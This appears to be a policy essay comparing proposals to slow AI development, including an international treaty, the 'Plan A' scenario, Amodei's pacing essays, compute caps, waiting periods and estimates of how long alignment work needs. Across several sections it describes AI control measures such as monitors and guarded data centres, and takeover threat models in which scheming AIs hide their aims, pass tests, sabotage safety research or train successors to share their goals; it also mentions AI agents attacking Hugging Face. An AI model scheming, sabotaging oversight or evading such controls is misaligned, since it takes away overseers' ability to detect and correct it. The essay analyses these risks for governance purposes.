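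The draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it could work here because so few people have the skills, perhaps 5,000 at the top companies, including a few hundred who are critical.

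#### Who would enforce it, and for how long

An executive council would run the treaty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act. Either could veto proposals from the technical staff, who would carry out inspections and adjust the limits. The council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other member countries. Countries would have to move nearly all their AI chips to declared sites so that the staff could check compliance.

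Members would respond to a violation with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, even in a country that had never signed. The attacking member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think it is safer to write these terms down than to leave countries guessing. Members would also have to accept the possibility of war with a nuclear power that refused to stop.

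The treaty has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up its large AI chip clusters or making them permanently unusable. Conditions for lifting the limits might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

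The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. Its designers warned that once models could do so, inspectors would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which is far more intrusive. According to Amodei, models can now do this, so a treaty signed today would need those extra controls from the beginning or would have to take some existing models out of use.

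#### Delay and the power to enforce

A halt lasting decades would delay whatever cures and wealth more capable AI could bring. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep the AI they have and gain new tools for particular jobs. This only partly answers the objection, because some of the largest hoped-for benefits depend on general AI doing science by itself. Their better reply is that if racing has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, it also has a 10 percent chance of losing all the later benefits, while most of those benefits would still be available after a delay. This argument offers much less to people who are seriously ill now, since they might die before the delayed cures arrive.

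Enforcement would also give governments new powers over researchers and computing, and the United States and China would have great power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, and suggest shared control, more openness and limits on the powers' scope. But they think having no treaty would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and if the system obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it.

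The treaty looks safer than rule by a handful of people through superintelligence. But they could rule that way only if someone had solved alignment well enough to make the superintelligence obey, which MIRI considers unlikely. The treaty's powers, by contrast, would exist from the day it took effect and might last for decades. Barnett and Scher rated lock-in a medium risk under their favoured scenario, and the other three risks low.

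### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, aims to keep the protection of a global deal while giving up fewer of the benefits. It is a story about how the next fourteen years should go. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without a deal between the United States and China.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes America makes only good decisions while other countries follow their own interests. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances in AI, an American president proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees because it has similar fears, and because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. Both countries then open their data centres to each other's auditors.

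In the story, companies train more capable AI from the early 2030s under a ceiling that both governments raise together. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment. The countries go on to superintelligence in 2040 only because that research has succeeded by then. Otherwise the pause could continue indefinitely.

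Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described four principles behind the plan in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments should buy time by preventing runaway automated research. Companies should publish how they train their models. Several companies in several countries should be allowed to reach the same level. If the deal breaks down, countries should be able to destroy the computing capacity built under it, so that nobody can restart the race from a stronger position. Governments could make this possible with remote kill switches, or by putting new data centres in countries where a rival could easily reach them.

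The plan stops AI development at expert level because Kokotajlo thinks such AI would be useful enough to transform the economy but still weak enough to control. In Alexander's description, the systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the limit can't be set higher.

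If the plan works, people would not have to wait long for AI's benefits, even with a slowdown. In the scenario, economic output can double every year, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the government pays everyone a dividend. Alexander expects cancer cures by 2035. These forecasts are the plan's best reply to people who worry about delay, but the reply depends on expert-level AI being extraordinarily productive. If AI turns out to be much less useful, people would give up more of the benefits they hope for from better systems during the pause. Alexander thinks that AI would also be less dangerous in that case, and that little of the plan would then matter.

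The people who proposed Plan A do not consider it safe. They give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does, which he calls Russian roulette with everyone. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent risk unacceptable. But Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, so by his estimates Plan A would still remove most of the danger.

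In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan holds back software but lets countries keep building chips. If the deal failed, a new race would start with far more computing power and go faster. Kokotajlo accepts that there could be ten or even a hundred times as much, which is why the plan includes ways to destroy it. But he would also be happy with a version that banned new data centres and let software improve. He prefers to restrict software because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because extra computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

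### A managed decade or a longer halt

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a full halt, which his group calls Plan S, mainly because he does not expect a halt to last. Alexander adds that if the world waited fifty years, the agreement would probably collapse and leave the world back where it started. A hidden project could also catch up during a halt, whereas governments under Plan A could raise the ceiling fast enough to stay ahead of it. Dangerous training also gets easier to hide as chips and algorithms improve. And during each year of waiting, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen without better AI to help prevent it. Alexander thinks these considerations allow a delay of a decade or two, or perhaps a few, but not an indefinite one.

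Plan A would also give alignment researchers more help from AI. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in ten years without such help, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest, expert-level AI systems, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years.

Supporters of the treaty think building AI that can automate AI research is the dangerous part. Their draft is meant to stop development before that point, and Plan A deliberately goes past it. If nobody can tell in advance where a dangerous ability will appear, governments raising a ceiling step by step might allow it without noticing. Guarded data centres would help keep the systems from escaping but would do less to stop them from quietly sabotaging the research, so Plan A also needs researchers to make the systems honest before relying on their work. Much of the disagreement between the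 two camps is about whether making them honest is easier than aligning superintelligence directly.

They also disagree about secrecy. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" (a model's trained parameters). MIRI's draft would make it illegal to publish some of that material. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research could lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that monitoring large data centres would then no longer help. One of the plan's designers replied that restricting what researchers can tell each other would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. Restricting research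 would therefore not stop the two governments from cheating each other.

Advocates of a longer halt also need a use for the extra decades. One suggestion in the same discussion was to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo's side replied that raising the whole population's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. Still, the group included Plan S as a serious option that "might even be better than Plan A", and Kokotajlo said he might switch to it if it turned out to be more stable and easier to achieve.

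### Ceding ground to authoritarian states

Either proposal would require the United States to give up its lead over China. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their treaty. Plan A would go further by helping Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Alexander says China would sign because it prefers a tie to losing, but many Americans would not want to sign because they would be trading a lead for a tie.

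MIRI answers that there is nothing to win, because if the first superintelligence escapes its makers' control, it matters little whether they were American or Chinese. Under a treaty, China would have to stop as well. Kokotajlo's answer does not depend on alignment being hard. He argues that preventing a runaway takeoff is the best protection against dictatorship, because a six-month lead can become overwhelming during a takeoff but means little when progress is slow. Publishing training methods would also make it harder for a president or a chief executive to give AI secret loyalties. When the interviewer suggested that the plan gives both governments a lot of power over AI, Kokotajlo replied that it spreads power more widely than any other plan he knows for building superhuman AI, though he allowed that a full shutdown might spread it even more widely.

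That is a reasonable answer to the fear that one government will dominate the rest, but it is less help to people who already live under an authoritarian government. Plan A would let that government share in expert-level AI, and even MIRI's stricter treaty would let it keep using existing models to watch its citizens. Kokotajlo's answer also doesn't persuade someone who thinks democracies could align their AI while they are ahead. For that person, accepting a shared ceiling means giving up a real advantage to protect against a danger that careful developers could have handled themselves.

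## The case for slowing together at home while staying ahead abroad

The MIRI treaty and Plan A both need China's agreement. A third position, which gained many supporters in 2026, can start without it. Companies in democratic countries would slow down together, under law if necessary, while their governments kept advanced chips from China and protected the American lead. They would seek an agreement with China but would not wait for one. This would let American companies use the lead over China to work on safety, which no single company can do while its American rivals are only weeks or months behind.

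### The employees' statement

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* gave the idea much of its momentum. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not propose starting at home.

The statement had 1,224 signatures the day after it came out and later reached 1,386. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. The list is therefore better evidence of views among senior researchers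 and at Anthropic than across the industry's workforce.

People could sign the statement without thinking that AI was already moving too fast. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording played down the danger, since some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation above 90 percent. Mowshowitz thought that the statement was deliberately vague, and that the signatures this attracted made it worthwhile.

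A week later, the AI Futures Project suggested beginning with domestic rules and extending them abroad when possible. The US government could impose such rules without negotiating with anyone. A domestic slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. The project argued that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

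### Amodei's two essays

Amodei adopted a similar plan on September 12. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, attributes the change to the acceleration of automated AI research and to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He still did not want companies to stop training models.

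The September essay sets out three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working among their staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

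In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei expects to need the government's help. In the third step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side is complying. The November essay adds that the United States should keep its chip export controls in place while it pursues this coordination.

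Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on what researchers would do with the time. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, because they can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. This is a good reason to think a month of safety research is more useful now than it was in 2023. It does not establish that a year or two would be enough, and Amodei does not claim that it would.

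Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all endorsed the idea within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed, and the White House called the alarm a hoax. But the executives who endorsed the idea had not agreed to any particular rule. Three days after Amodei's essay came out, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, noted that the rest of the industry had barely engaged with its details. Companies had not settled whether a paced developer should limit its models' abilities or its research computing. Leicht added that if a single major developer refused to join, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

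Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes a law. It again rejects stopping or pausing AI, which Amodei considers both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing the last of these, he says, it would stop. The law would rest on five principles:

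1. A company assesses the risks whenever it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as public release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.
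5. A company may not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both provisions, along with the three export-control bills that Amodei backs. He objects that Amodei never argues for his claim that good choices can make the risks "very small".

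### Waiting periods

Companies have used AI to write code and filter training data for years, so a ban on all AI assistance in AI research would also forbid a lot of harmless work. At the other extreme, an AI could build its successor, which would build another, with nobody understanding the process. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and proposes the waiting period to prevent it. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

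Suppose a company finishes a much better model on March 1 and must wait 90 days before using it for research. Until the end of May, its researchers have to build the next model with older AI, so the company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. The wait therefore matters more as AI does more of the research. If AI turns out to contribute little, the rule slows the company only a little, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that a takeoff is coming.

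Waiting also gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor. A misaligned model could sabotage the research or train the next model to share its goals. In August the AI Futures Project suggested letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, partly to postpone that danger. Companies would then probably release a model to the public before using it in their own research, so outsiders would see what the most advanced AI could do before it helped build something better.

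Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. It lasts 14 days, much less than he wants in law, and staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls it an experiment.

### Caps on research computing

A compute cap limits the share of a company's processing power that goes into making AI more capable. The company can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a hypothetical company that cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. The share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for other research, including safety work, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

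A compute cap slows a company immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, when AI is doing more of the research. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

To enforce a cap, auditors need to know how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job, classify it as capability research or something else, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a waiting period needs the same audits, because without them a company could use its new model for forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

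Classifying research as safety or capability work is the difficult part, since much of it improves both. The AI Futures Project's August proposal partly avoids the problem by requiring companies to publish the research they do with the chips allocated to safety. A company that secretly used those chips for capability research would pay for the research and then have to share the results with its competitors. But publication could make the safety research worse, because a company would be reluctant to run experiments on its best models if that exposed how they work.

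It also matters where the compute for safety research comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that could take this compute from customers, capability research or both. When Gan assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduced the chance to 51 percent. When Gan assumed 25 percent, the same change reduced it to 14 percent. None of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by more than one further percentage point.

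In that model, nearly all of the benefit comes from more safety research and almost none from slowing down. But Gan's regulator limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about a slowdown lasting many years. It is still evidence against a cap that sends most of the freed chips to customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example. A law that also set a minimum for safety research would guard against this.

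### How much delay the rules would buy

The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports how waiting periods would affect two milestones. The earlier milestone is AI that can do all AI research as well as the best people, and the later one is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

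| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Six weeks can be a large commercial sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than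 a few months apart, but it does much less to postpone dangerous AI because Anthropic's other research continues.

A cap would do far more. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by about a year. They think even this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more lasting, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

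All these estimates are uncertain, and the figures for waiting periods are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company could improve its AI in many small steps and use each one immediately, the real delay would be shorter.

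The model also assumes that takeoff is close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They rely on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so even the forecast's starting point is uncertain.

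A more controversial assumption is that AI able to do all AI research will soon learn to do everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this step. They think AI would still need data from other fields, which it cannot get by doing more AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic are not evidence either way on this point.

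In one variant of the model, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) supposes that AI gets better at judging the real value of a research result only a sixth as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. That one change moved the projected date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is several times the effect of the proposed waiting period. Because the estimates depend so much on such assumptions, they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. They suggest that a strict cap delays AI much more than a 60-to-90-day wait, and that postponing a single training run does very little.

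### Protection for the companies in front

Some critics suspect that the proposed rules would mainly help the companies asking for them. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would gain most from Amodei's plan, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei wrote in September that critics had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself, for supporting earlier AI laws.

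A percentage cap could protect the biggest developers. If every company may use up to 15 percent of its compute for capability research, a company with ten times as many chips as its challenger can still do ten times as much research. The challenger could no longer make up the difference by using a larger share of its chips for research. The established company would also have more computing power to sell to customers, and stricter export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

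Other parts of the plan would hurt the leaders. It puts no burden on a small company until that company gets near the frontier. A waiting period most hurts the company that has just built the best model, and it gives rivals time to catch up. Amodei also opposes two things that a company trying to protect itself would normally want: a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading cannot show whether they thought it would keep competitors out.

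Even if the accusation is partly right, the rules may not be a bad idea, because a law can reduce the risk of catastrophe and also make its supporters richer. Legislators could limit the advantage by setting a lower percentage for the companies with the most chips. They could also leave enforcement to evaluators the industry does not pay.

A law would also remove the antitrust risk of the companies' own agreement, but Leicht and Singer thought in September that Congress was unlikely to pass one in time and that President Trump was not interested. The Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh noted in a second *AI* newsletter (2026), so Congress may become more willing to act.

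### Whether the lead is long enough

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied to Amodei's second essay on December 1. Lifland supports outside evaluators and waiting periods, but objects that Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Amodei never quite says this, but Lifland infers it from how little Amodei writes about international coordination in the essay. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Lifland does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them.

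Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, but he wants an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a domestic slowdown could add roughly a year at most. That would barely meet the low end of what he wants and would leave no margin for theft or a mistake.

A well-run domestic system might greatly reduce the danger but still leave an enormous risk. In an illustrative example the AI Futures Project gave in August, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and such a system reduces that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. With three frontier companies, each would run an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

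Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then go as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback is close to the domestic slowdown Amodei wants, but Amodei would start with it instead of pausing development first.

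Amodei's best reply is that a lead measured in months understates the American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this could make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast as its rival's when their AI is equally good. The American company could then match its rival's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security, without its lead shrinking.

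In a hypothetical case, an American company working at full speed is 12 months from a dangerous level of AI, and a Chinese rival needs 12 months to reach the American company's present position. If the rival then works at the slower speed that Parrack's estimate implies, it needs about another 23 months, for a total of 35. The American company could therefore take nearly two years longer than planned without falling behind its rival. If it kept six months of that time in reserve, it could still slow down by about 17 months. That is within the range Amodei asks for, even though the company started only a year ahead.

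The calculation depends on chip controls holding and on the rival not stealing the American company's work. The result would also be worse for the United States if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. A slowdown might help prevent theft by giving companies time to secure their models. If they raced ahead instead, China could steal a more dangerous model soon after an American company built it. Parrack adds that safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a company that worked more carefully might lose less time than it expected.

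Amodei could also reject Lifland's premise that alignment will take many years. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies work, and that research on today's models could achieve a lot quickly. If he is right, a chip advantage could provide most of the time needed. But if Lifland is right, even the two extra years in the hypothetical case would run out long before the work was done, and the companies would need China's agreement to keep going slowly.

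## How long safety work needs

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk from advanced AI, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The choice between a lead and a treaty depends largely on how long the work takes. If three months are enough, a careful company with a modest lead could finish it alone. If it takes three years, the company would probably need its government to restrain domestic rivals and protect a long lead over foreign ones. If it takes thirty years, only an agreement between rival countries could provide the time.

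Nobody has measured how long safety work takes, because nobody has finished it. The published figures are expert judgements, and they vary widely.

### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios that differ in political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up to prevent an AI takeover. More political will allows more time for safety work.

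- **Plan A:** Countries cooperate closely, which allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years for a concentrated safety effort.
- **Plan C:** A leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on alignment, then makes a fast and possibly "janky" handoff to AI.
- **Plan D:** Company leaders give little support. A small team inside the company uses a limited amount of compute to get safety research out of AI systems and to prepare a handoff that might be safe.
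- **Plan E:** Hardly anyone makes an effort, so the main task left is to build political will.

The AI Futures Project calls its own proposal Plan A, which also needs a strong international agreement and lasts about as long.

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These plans differ in more than time. A world that had agreed to ten years of caution would probably also spend more on safety and pay more attention to bad news, so the drop from 75 to 7 percent does not measure the effect of ten extra years alone.

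Ten years might still not satisfy everyone, because the 7 percent risk Greenblatt estimates in that case is not far below the level Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

Greenblatt still concludes that people should focus most of their effort on improving Plans C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This advice concerns where effort is likely to help and does not imply that a few months would make anyone safe.

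### The estimates compared

Greenblatt returned to the question in February 2026 in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which separates the time people need before a handoff from the time AI systems need after it. The table lists both figures with the others.

| Source | Date | Time | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | February 2026 | About 1 month | AI systems managing the remaining risks after a good handoff |
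| Redwood Research | February 2026 | At least a few months | People working out how to make the handoff safe |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | October 2025 | 2 to 9 months | One company's alignment work before a fast handoff |
| Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | Probably more than a year | Solving alignment on the way to superintelligence |
| Amodei | September 2026 | An extra 1 to 2 years | Greatly reducing the risk |
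| Greenblatt, Plan B | October 2025 | 1 to 3 years | A safety effort with government backing |
| Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | A few years | Solving alignment once a billion fast, honest AI researchers are helping |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | October 2025 | About 10 years | Heavy safety investment and a slow takeoff |
| Lifland, replying to Amodei's second essay | December 2026 | Many years | Making the risk very small |
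| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Possibly decades | Enough confidence to lift a ban on superintelligence |

Estimates of how long safety work needs range from a month to decades, partly because they cover different tasks. The one-month estimate counts only the time after people have built AI systems they can trust, which may be the hardest part. Greenblatt gives such systems a more than 90 percent chance of then managing with about a month of lead, but adds a question mark to the number.

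That optimism comes from a plan in which people hand off the work of aligning a superintelligence to AI systems. These systems would need to be about as capable as top human experts, and honest and sensible enough to make the next generation more trustworthy than they are. If the first systems are good enough, later ones improve on them. Otherwise, later systems inherit their mistakes, and extra time after the handoff may not help.

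Greenblatt earlier wanted AI systems at this level to have more than three years before anyone built something far smarter. Both figures can be right, since the longer one was a goal and the shorter one is what might be enough in a rush. The AI systems could also use their first weeks to gain more time, for example by helping governments coordinate.

People also have different levels of risk in mind. Amodei's year or two is meant to reduce the risk greatly, while Lifland's many years are meant to make it very small.

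### What makes the work long or short

Alignment work should go much faster if developers can see their mistakes. When an AI misbehaves openly in a test, researchers can change its training and test it again. Scheming would make this much harder, because a scheming AI behaves well to hide aims of its own and can pass the same tests as an honest one.

An 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Kokotajlo why OpenAI could not simply keep fixing problems as they appeared, the way it would after the attack on Hugging Face. He answered that a misaligned AI could hide the problem until it was too late to fix.

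Redwood Research gives scheming a similar weight, attributing to schemers most of the risk that remains for a careful developer with months of lead. Without them, much of the work would look like ordinary engineering, in which researchers build good tests, improve the AI's results and check that the improvement holds in new situations. Developers would do some of this anyway because customers want AI that does difficult work well, but a schemer waiting for an opportunity to act would satisfy customers just as well.

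#### How much AI can speed it up

AI labour could compress years of research into months. Suppose AI systems think 50 times as fast as people and do 3 million person-years of work each year, a fifth of it on alignment. Two months of that alignment work would equal about eight years of work by 12,000 experts. If AI can do most alignment work unsupervised, a lead of a few months looks like ample time.

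Before the handoff, though, human review still limits how much AI can speed up safety research. The alignment roadmap for a careful company assumes that safety research will go only about three times as fast, on average, during a period when AI makes capability researchers 3 to 15 times as productive. Safety research gains less because its results are harder to check.

Safety work may also slow each new generation of AI. Redwood Research thinks the extra work could become negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves, or could be ten times the work of making the AI more capable. At the high end, a developer that needed one month of research to make its next model more capable would need ten more months, with the same staff and chips, to make it trustworthy, so a nine-month lead would not cover one generation.

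#### What AI cannot speed up

If one part of a job stays slow, speeding up the rest helps less and less. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Redwood Research applies it to the handoff by comparing AI systems that work 20 times as fast as people with systems that work 500 times as fast. The difference matters little if people first need a few months to understand and check things.

In an illustrative case, a leading developer has nine usable months to do safety work that would take five years at human speed. The table shows how long the work takes if AI can speed up everything except the part in the first column.

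| Work AI cannot speed up | Total time, AI 20 times as fast | Total time, AI 500 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 6 months | About 3 months |
| 12 months | About 14 months | About 12 months |

Nine months is plenty of time in the first row but too little in the second, even though both rows start with the same amount of work. In the second row, the leader would still run out of time no matter how much faster AI became.

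Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting more than a year are mostly about work of this kind. He thinks developers will have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design. Safer designs may also need more compute, which can mean longer training. Each delay might last only a few months, but the delays add up. He also appeals to common sense, arguing that people have never solved a problem this deep in three months.

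Some alignment researchers also expect to need new theory, which can take one person years of thought and does not go much faster when more people join. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could speed up this work by finishing a long chain of reasoning sooner, but 50 extra copies at human speed might only start 50 different chains.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a related limit on all automated research. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the ability to divide up the work and combine the results. In the past, inputs were usually scarcer, but coordination could become the bigger problem if automation makes inputs grow extremely quickly. That would make it harder for millions of AI systems to finish alignment in a few weeks, but it would also hold back capability research, which would slow the takeoff and give safety researchers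 longer to work.

### How takeoff speed changes the value of a lead

Safety researchers have plenty of time in a slow takeoff even if no developer slows down, but in a fast one almost all of their time has to come from careful developers' lead over their rivals.

Suppose a leader has a usable lead of nine months and uses all of it to lengthen its takeoff. Suppose also that the safety work needs two years from the start of the takeoff.

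| Takeoff at full speed | Takeoff after spending the lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 months | Too short |
| 18 months | 27 months | Long enough only because of the lead |
| 10 years | 10 years and 9 months | Long enough without the lead |

A nine-month lead makes the difference under the AI Futures Project's working figure of 18 months. But someone who expects a six-month takeoff could conclude that only a much longer delay would help, and someone who expects a ten-year takeoff might see little reason for either a lead or a treaty.

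The example keeps the amount of safety work fixed, which is too simple. A faster takeoff probably means AI is better at research, so the safety work might go faster too. But if only the parts that AI can do unsupervised go faster, people will have less time for the rest.

A fast takeoff also makes it harder for a developer to use its lead at the right moment. A developer that plans to stop when its AI reaches a certain level has to notice when that happens. If AI improves as much in a month as it used to in a year, the results of a test that takes six weeks to run and interpret could arrive after the AI has passed that level.

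At the other extreme, Redwood Research considers a slow takeoff in which AI takes 20 years to go from doubling software engineers' productivity to automating AI research, and another 20 to become far smarter than people. The case for delaying such a takeoff much further is less clear, since many people alive today would die before they could benefit from better AI.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They are not a forecast, and nobody quoted in this section has proposed them. Suppose a developer is unsure how long the remaining safety work will take and assigns these probabilities:

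| Time the work needs | Probability | Time if all of it goes three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10% | About 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 15% | 4 months |
| 4 years | 25% | 16 months |
| 15 years | 25% | 5 years |
| 50 years | 25% | About 17 years |

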